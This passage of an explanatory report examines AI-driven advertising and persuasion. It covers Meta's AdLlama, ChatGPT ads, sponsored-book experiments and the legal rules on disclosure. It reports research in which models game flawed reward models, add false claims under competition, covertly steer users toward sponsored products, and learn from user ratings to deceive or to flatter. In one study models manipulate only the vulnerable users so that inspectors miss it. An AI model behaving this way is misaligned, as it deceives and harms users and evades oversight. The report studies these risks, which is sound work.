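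Training a model to score well on a flawed reward model can make its output worse. After a certain point in training, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used an earlier version of the model, which they chose with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

They then tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who produced about 640,000 versions of their adverts. They randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had click rates 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be trivial or twice as large. Simply dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a gain of 13%.

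About two more people clicked for every thousand who saw an advert. This effect is tiny compared with what chatbots achieve in conversation, but Jiang and colleagues point out that such gains are hard to find on a platform that has already been refining its adverts for years. The gain was also measured across all of these advertisers' new adverts of the relevant kind, including those for which they rejected every suggestion, so it may have been larger among adverts that used AdLlama's text.

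Better writing may not explain all of it, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, which gave Meta's software more to choose from. The test compared AdLlama with another AI, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better adverts than people do.

Clicks are weaker evidence of persuasion than purchases, and even a purchase does not show that an advert persuaded the buyer. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. An advert that promises a surprising secret may attract many clicks from people who leave at once, and other people click on their way to buying something they had already chosen. The experiment randomised advertisers, not viewers, so it shows that AdLlama caused more clicks, but not that anyone who saw its adverts wanted the product more.

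### Automating the whole campaign

Platforms are taking over several advertising jobs, including writing the text. Meta's automated tools are called Advantage+. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and material such as pictures, and the system decides who sees which version, where it appears and what it costs. Google has similar products called Performance Max and AI Max. Madison and Wall estimate that automated campaigns of this kind receive about 12% of American advertising spending, up from 2% in 2023, and will receive 27% by 2030.

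Meta reportedly hoped to automate advertising completely by the end of 2026, so that a business would need only a goal and a credit card. In April, marketers told Marketing Brew they thought this was much further off (*How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, 2026). In June, Meta announced a system in which advertisers provide only context and guidance (Hale, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, 2026). In October, it added AI agents to the software that advertisers use to run campaigns (Engage, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*, 2026). It also introduced a studio that produces different versions of the same video (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026).

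Advertisers used to tailor their messages by choosing an audience and writing for it. Meta's newer matching system, Andromeda, works better when they upload many different adverts and let the software find out who responds to which. One agency told Marketing Brew that a client's request for 300 pieces of material had grown to 1,000. In the *Levers* experiments, giving a chatbot personal details about its target did very little to make it more persuasive. Andromeda doesn't need a theory about which argument suits which person, because it can show people different adverts and measure their responses.

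As a result, advertisers know less about what they are buying. Some complain that Meta switches on new automated features without telling them, although since March 2026 it has remembered advertisers' choices to opt out of automated changes to their material. Digiday raises the more basic question of whether these systems produce extra sales or only improve the reported results. The software can show ads to people who were about to buy anyway and count their purchases, and the platform measures the results of the campaigns it runs.

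This weakens the case that automation will produce ever more persuasive adverts. A platform that learns from purchases without a control group may mainly be getting better at predicting who will buy, but it will charge advertisers as if its adverts had persuaded those people.

### What competition does to accuracy

Advertisers also compete with each other, and a model may learn to win by misleading people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred.

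One method trained the models to imitate the winning messages. The other, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what each audience member would think. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self minus 50%, in percentage points. The other figures are the share of messages with each problem.

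| Task | Problem | Qwen's gain | Qwen, before and after | Llama's gain | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misdescribing the product | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
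| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In nine of the ten cases, the problem became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The 188.6% increase they report in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Their summary of the election results also combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Most of the absolute changes are small, but on a platform that carries billions of messages, even a small change would produce a great many false claims.

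Winning and misleading are also only loosely related. Qwen misdescribed products more often after training but hardly won more customers, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age and income, the models won at least as often in most comparisons. Misdescribed products and populist language increased again, but disinformation in the election messages didn't change on average.

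A simulated audience can't return the watch case after finding that it isn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on other knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. They showed some of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. That supports the gain in sales appeal, though the raters weren't spending money and had no product to inspect. Nobody tested the election or social media messages on real people.

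An advertiser using Meta's system has to approve each text and usually knows what the product is made of, a protection the simulation lacked. Full automation would remove that protection unless the platform added its own check.

### Whether platforms will be first

The big platforms have an incentive to use strong persuasion on the public, though they won't necessarily be the first to do so. One per cent of Meta's forecast advertising revenue is $2.4 billion, thousands of times what it would cost to collect a set of persuasive conversations as large as the one in the *Levers* experiments. The platforms also have the audience, which gives them a constant supply of results.

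The platforms' reputation with advertisers might hold them back, but advertisers have stayed through years of scandals. Luke Stillman of Madison and Wall told Digiday that advertisers won't break the platforms' hold, because none of them is willing to leave. Even so, most of one agency's clients are wary of AI-generated images because of the legal risks, according to Marketing Brew, and a company that makes false claims in its adverts can face lawsuits.

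Competition law has so far had little effect on advertising platforms' advantages. In April 2025, an American judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two kinds of software for selling adverts on other companies' websites. One chooses which advert a page shows, and the other runs the auctions. In September 2026, Brinkema declined to make Google sell its auction business. Google must instead open its auctions to rival software and give websites more data about bids, for six years under a monitor, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. The Indian Express's *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google plans to appeal against the finding on its software for websites.

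Those remedies spread information about prices but don't give anyone else the records of which words worked on whom. They also don't cover adverts on Google's own search pages or on YouTube. Regulators could still go further. The European Commission has said that only a sale of part of Google's business would solve the same problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is suing Amazon over its advertising auctions (Marketing Brew, *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*). Amazon disputes the claims.

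Privacy rules can hurt platforms more. When Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. But such rules mainly limit what a platform may know about each person. AdLlama's reward model needed only the overall click rate of each text, which a platform could still collect under very strict privacy laws. Limits on tracking people across companies may even favour Amazon, which both shows the advert and records the sale.

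Rivals can copy some of this with open models. AdLlama was built on one, and by 2026 much better ones were free to download. A large retailer, a charity or a political party can test messages on its own mailing list and keep the results. It won't have seven million pairs, but it can learn from purchases or donations, which are a better signal than clicks.

Campaigns can bypass the platforms cheaply by using text messages and email, but most people ignore these, as most ignored the AI assistant in Wisconsin's court election. Platform companies also own some of the alternatives, such as Meta's WhatsApp. A campaign that advertises for people to talk to its chatbot still pays the platform, and by the Yale group's figures it pays far more for the ads than for computing. A platform can therefore profit from a highly persuasive chatbot that someone else built.

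In one sense, other persuaders are already ahead of the platforms. A small firm had an AI talking politics with Wisconsin voters in 2026, while the published evidence on Meta's system shows a modest gain in clicks. But platforms are likely to lead in training on real outcomes from hundreds of millions of people, probably first for shopping, where each success earns money and few people object.

### Closing a channel

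Political advertising earns the platforms much less than commercial advertising and causes them more trouble. In October 2025, Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the European Union, just as a new EU regulation came fully into force.

The regulation allowed political adverts but required each one to carry a label and disclose who had paid, how much, and whether it was targeted. Platforms could use people's personal data to target them only if they had consented separately to political advertising, and could not use sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity for profiling. Fines could reach 6% of a company's annual turnover. The regulation's definition of political advertising also covered attempts to influence legislation.

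Google had announced its decision in November 2024, complaining that the definition was too broad and that reliable data on local elections was lacking. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Meta's ban also covered adverts on social issues, so it affected campaigning charities as well as parties.

The companies gave up little revenue by leaving. Even in the United States, where campaigns spend far more, the advertising group WPP Media expected political advertising for the 2026 midterms to total $12.4 billion across all media, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026). That is about 1% of WARC's figure for global advertising.

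European campaigners could suddenly no longer buy an audience on Facebook, Instagram or YouTube, or learn from how people there responded to their adverts, even if they had the best persuasive model in the world. Two companies had made that decision without needing approval from voters or courts, and they could reverse it in the same way.

Politicians could still post for free, but the platforms' recommendation software determined how many people saw their posts. This favoured politicians with large followings over newcomers, who would have had to pay for attention. Covert operators lost the least. The University of Zurich's bots never used adverts, and people who invent journalists and think tanks were unlikely to declare who had paid for theirs.

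## Advertising and influence inside chatbots

The maker of a popular chatbot already has a capable model and people's attention, and it can collect outcome data if it sells advertising. Users also tell it what they want in their own words. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a quiet hotel in Lisbon under £120 a night has named the product, the budget and the argument that would win them over. Because they asked for advice, they may be less guarded than with a salesman. The company also doesn't have to pay to find them, whereas finding people through adverts was nearly the whole cost of the Yale group's conversations.

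Such a company can sell advertisers a place in or near its answers. It can also influence users without advertisers, by training the model on whatever users approve of or by deciding which positions the model will argue. A rule against hidden advertising doesn't cover these last two practices.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Sam Altman called adverts in AI answers "uniquely unsettling" and said advertising should be a last resort, according to Storyboard18. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that adverts would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive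 plans have no adverts.

ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers, labelled "sponsored". For example, someone planning a dinner party might see recipes followed by an advert for a grocer's hot sauce. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts they have responded to before. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI shows no adverts to users it believes are under 18, or near conversations about health or politics. Users can switch off personalisation, and those on the free plan can turn off adverts altogether if they accept fewer messages a day.

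The business grew quickly. Annualised revenue, in the table, is what a company would earn in a year if a recent period's pace continued.

| 2026 | Where adverts ran | Advertisers | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | United States | More than 600 | Over $100 million |
| End of August | More than 40 countries | Tens of thousands | $1 billion |
| October and November | 89 countries | More than 100,000 | $2 billion |
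| 30 November | 89 countries | More than 100,000 | $3 billion, from a single day |

The March figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, the August figures from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the October counts from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries instead of 89. The last figure should be treated with caution because it reflects sales of about $8 million on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. According to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she didn't want to oversell it.

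At the $2 billion pace, advertising makes up about 4% of OpenAI's revenue and is less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. That is $1.67 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI doesn't yet depend on advertisers, and it has plenty of room to earn more from each user. An OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. That is at least 200 million people a week.

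OpenAI has also changed what it sells. By the end of August, most campaigns were charged by the click or used bidding aimed at results such as purchases, and advertisers could install software that reports what people do on their websites afterwards. OpenAI therefore has the kind of outcome data that Meta and Google have collected for years. In November, it let businesses outside the United States build their own chat agents inside ChatGPT, and advertisers can pay to promote one as a "Sponsored Business Agent", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*. Users have to choose to talk to the agent and can see whose it is, but the advert is then a conversation, the medium in which AI has beaten expert humans at persuasion.

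### What the other companies chose

Google shows adverts by default to all users of its AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. The adverts come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google began showing them on desktop computers in May 2025 and had expanded to eleven more countries by that December. Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also carry adverts.

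Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, rather than placing adverts in the conversation itself. Someone who asks about hiking may see boots in their feed the next day. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for this, and at first it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea. This approach avoids the danger of biased advice because the assistant's answers don't need to change, but people may not connect the adverts they see with their chats.

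Elon Musk's xAI made the most far-reaching proposal. In August 2025, Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's chatbot, Grok, reasoning that someone with a problem wants to see a solution. This would place adverts within the chatbot's advice, which OpenAI has promised not to do.

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. Under its policy, Claude will not show sponsored links, let advertisers influence its responses, or include paid mentions of third-party products that users didn't ask about. Forgoing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns much of its money from companies that use Claude for programming and office work.

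### What happens when the adviser is told to sell

An advert below a chatbot's answer is very different from a paid opinion inside it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. In some groups, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

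| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

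Chance alone would have given 20%. The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero. Most people noticed nothing. When the chatbot was told to persuade, 22.3% said they had sensed bias, and 14.6% did when it was also told to hide its persuasion.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. A sponsor gained 34 extra customers in every hundred only when the model took the sponsor's side. All five models were about equally effective at this, so the result doesn't depend on one company's training. It supports OpenAI's decision to keep adverts separate from answers, and shows how much an advertiser would gain if OpenAI stopped doing so.

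The models promoted the sponsored books largely by neglecting the others. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, and they attached warnings and reservations to the rivals. Users who saw more of these reservations were more likely to choose a sponsored book, although the models may have expressed more of them to people who were already easy to persuade. The bias lay in what the models left out. They rarely made anything up, so a user who checked every sentence would have found little that was false.

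It is less clear how much harm this did. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the experiment, about 5% of participants changed their minds and took the dollar, which Salvi and colleagues call modest. Only about 35% had wanted the book to begin with, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up.

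Real sponsors pay most to promote products with high margins, which may be worse value. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when gently prompted by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. The paper also reports that a short request for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. However, the people who most need the table don't know they are being sold something, so they may not think to ask for one.

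*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests why a company might be tempted to put adverts in a chatbot's replies. In the experiment, 179 participants used a chatbot that either had no adverts or worked products into its replies, with or without a disclosure. People found replies with undisclosed adverts more credible and helpful than replies without adverts. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no adverts. Once participants learned what the chatbot was doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

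### Whether advertising will corrupt the advice

In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that it will, mainly from the history of search. Google was once remarkably good at finding useful pages. After two decades of relying on advertising, which typically makes up 80% to 90% of Google's revenue, its results are in their view crowded with junk and with adverts that are sometimes hard to tell from the rest. AI companies face the same temptation, and a chatbot can be more persuasive than search results because it can answer each of a user's doubts. If it recommends an airline, the user can't tell whether the airline is the best choice or paid for the recommendation.

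The comparison with search is fair, but search changed slowly, as it came to depend more on advertisers. OpenAI gets about 4% of its revenue from advertising, so it isn't that dependent on them. The other part of Schneier and Sanders's argument, that AI is persuasive, is stronger now than when they wrote. Schneier and Sanders relied on reviews that found AI about as persuasive as people, and the best evidence from newer experiments indicates that it is more persuasive.

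OpenAI's main reply is its separation rule, under which adverts are labelled, appear below the answer and do not change it. If the rule holds, the book experiment suggests that adverts in ChatGPT will influence users little more than adverts on a search page do. Some users suspect that the answers themselves contain paid placements, but any brand recommendation from a chatbot can raise that suspicion, whether or not it was paid for.

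Outsiders could partly check the rule. Suppose a hotel chain appears in 20% of answers about hotels on the plan without adverts, and an auditor wants to know whether it appears in 22% on the free plan. With the sample-size formula used for elections, the test needs

$$15.7 \times \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

questions on each plan, which software could ask in an afternoon. Unfortunately, paying users may also get a different model, which could recommend different hotels for innocent reasons. And if a company trained a bias into the models on every plan, the comparison would show nothing.

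Companies also reply that they would lose their users' trust, and with it their subscribers. Schneier and Sanders agree that trust could set a company apart from its competitors. In both experiments, the reactions of people who learned the truth show that the danger to companies is real. But it only deters influence that people notice, and most people in the book experiment didn't notice it. OpenAI reported in March that its adverts had not affected its measures of trust. One would expect that result whether the adverts were harmless or nobody could tell they were being influenced, so it doesn't settle much.

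I find access the most persuasive argument for adverts. Friar said in Davos that OpenAI's mission was to benefit all of humanity and not only those who can pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Running a chatbot for a billion people is expensive, and without adverts the free version would probably be worse or smaller. But poorer users then get their advice with adverts attached. They may also get a worse product than they could. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), improving the plan with adverts tempts premium subscribers to switch down, so the company can gain by making its middle plans worse and charging more for the top one.

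Schneier and Sanders want governments to give people control over their data, ban adverts for dangerous products, require disclosure of paid endorsements, and fund public AI models without advertisers. Public models would remove the commercial motive to influence users but leave a political one, because a government would own them.

### Training on approval

A model can learn to manipulate its users even if nobody is paying for the manipulation. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models learned to falsely confirm failed bookings and to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else.

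This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If it occurs in 2% of conversations, an inspector who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no examples. Williams and colleagues also found that adding safety training sometimes helped and sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and the models were trained mainly on their ratings, so the study shows what can happen under strong pressure but provides little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

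Ratings from ChatGPT's users contributed to the flattery of a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated that model more highly and were keener to use it again, so a company that trained on those ratings would get a more flattering model.

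Advertising could add to this pressure. A company paid for each advert viewed earns more when people ask more questions, and one paid by results earns more when they buy. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses the incentive to keep people asking questions. The incentive to sell needn't affect the advice, as long as the company doesn't train the model that writes the answers on data about clicks and purchases. Meta has already trained a model on clicks, but that model writes adverts and isn't presented as an adviser.

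### What the owner lets the model argue

An owner can also simply tell the model what to say. The best-documented examples concern Grok, because xAI changed its instructions clumsily and in public:

- In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it.
- In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated things such as baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing a particular answer on a political topic, and it started to publish Grok's instructions.
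- In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line and apologised.

Subtler changes probably matter more. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that xAI's revisions had by July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions the newspaper tested. A shift like that draws fewer complaints than Grok's remarks about Hitler did. xAI's publication of Grok's instructions helped the newspaper trace the shift, but a company can also introduce the same slant through post-training, where outsiders can't read it.

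Hackenburg and colleagues worry that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most capable AI. They point out that giving everyone the same access, the usual remedy, could shift power to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue. Suppose both sides in a referendum on free bus travel rent the same model at the same price, and it moves people 10 points when it argues in favour and 8 when it argues against. Among voters who hear equally from both, the supporters gain 2 points. Such a difference can arise without the supplier planning it. In the American election experiment, the chatbots made less accurate claims when arguing for Trump than when arguing for Harris, although nobody had asked them to.

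An owner's influence is harder to see in a chatbot than in a newspaper. Democracies have always coped with newspaper owners who push their opinions, but readers generally know a paper's politics and can see what it tells everyone else. A chatbot answers each person in private, and most people assume it is neutral. Competition limits the owner's influence somewhat because users can ask another company's model. People also resist a chatbot more when they think it is biased against their side, so an owner who wanted influence would do best to keep a reputation for having no opinions.

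### The rules in force

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to sell something or win a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. Hidden paid recommendations were already illegal in much of the world. EU consumer law bans paid promotion presented as editorial content, and American regulators treat undisclosed paid endorsements as deceptive. None of these laws was written specifically for chatbots that give advice, but a company that secretly took money for its chatbot's recommendations would have trouble avoiding them.

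The AI label is the weakest of these protections. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested it on 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. Everyone talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. Their opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of both groups knew they were talking to a machine, so the label gave them no new information. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points.

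That looks inconsistent with the book experiment, where a warning and labels removed only about a sixth of what the persuasion had added. But the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups there has a margin of error of nearly seven points, and the two groups took part some weeks apart, so the labels may have had a larger effect or none. The disclosures also differed, since shoppers learned only that the chatbot would promote some books, while the British participants read how it planned to persuade them and that it had been told to hide this. People may also mind being steered towards a novel less than towards a policy.

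Current law mostly doesn't require the stronger disclosure, which may be the kind that works. The EU's disclosure rules for political adverts come closest, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that those rules don't govern chatbots. Campaigns have little reason to disclose the instructions voluntarily, because participants who read them also wanted heavier penalties for the campaign. Someone would also have to be able to check that the operator was telling the truth about its instructions. Even then, disclosure could cover only what the operator knows, and if a model learned flattery from its users' ratings, there is no instruction to flatter that the operator could disclose.
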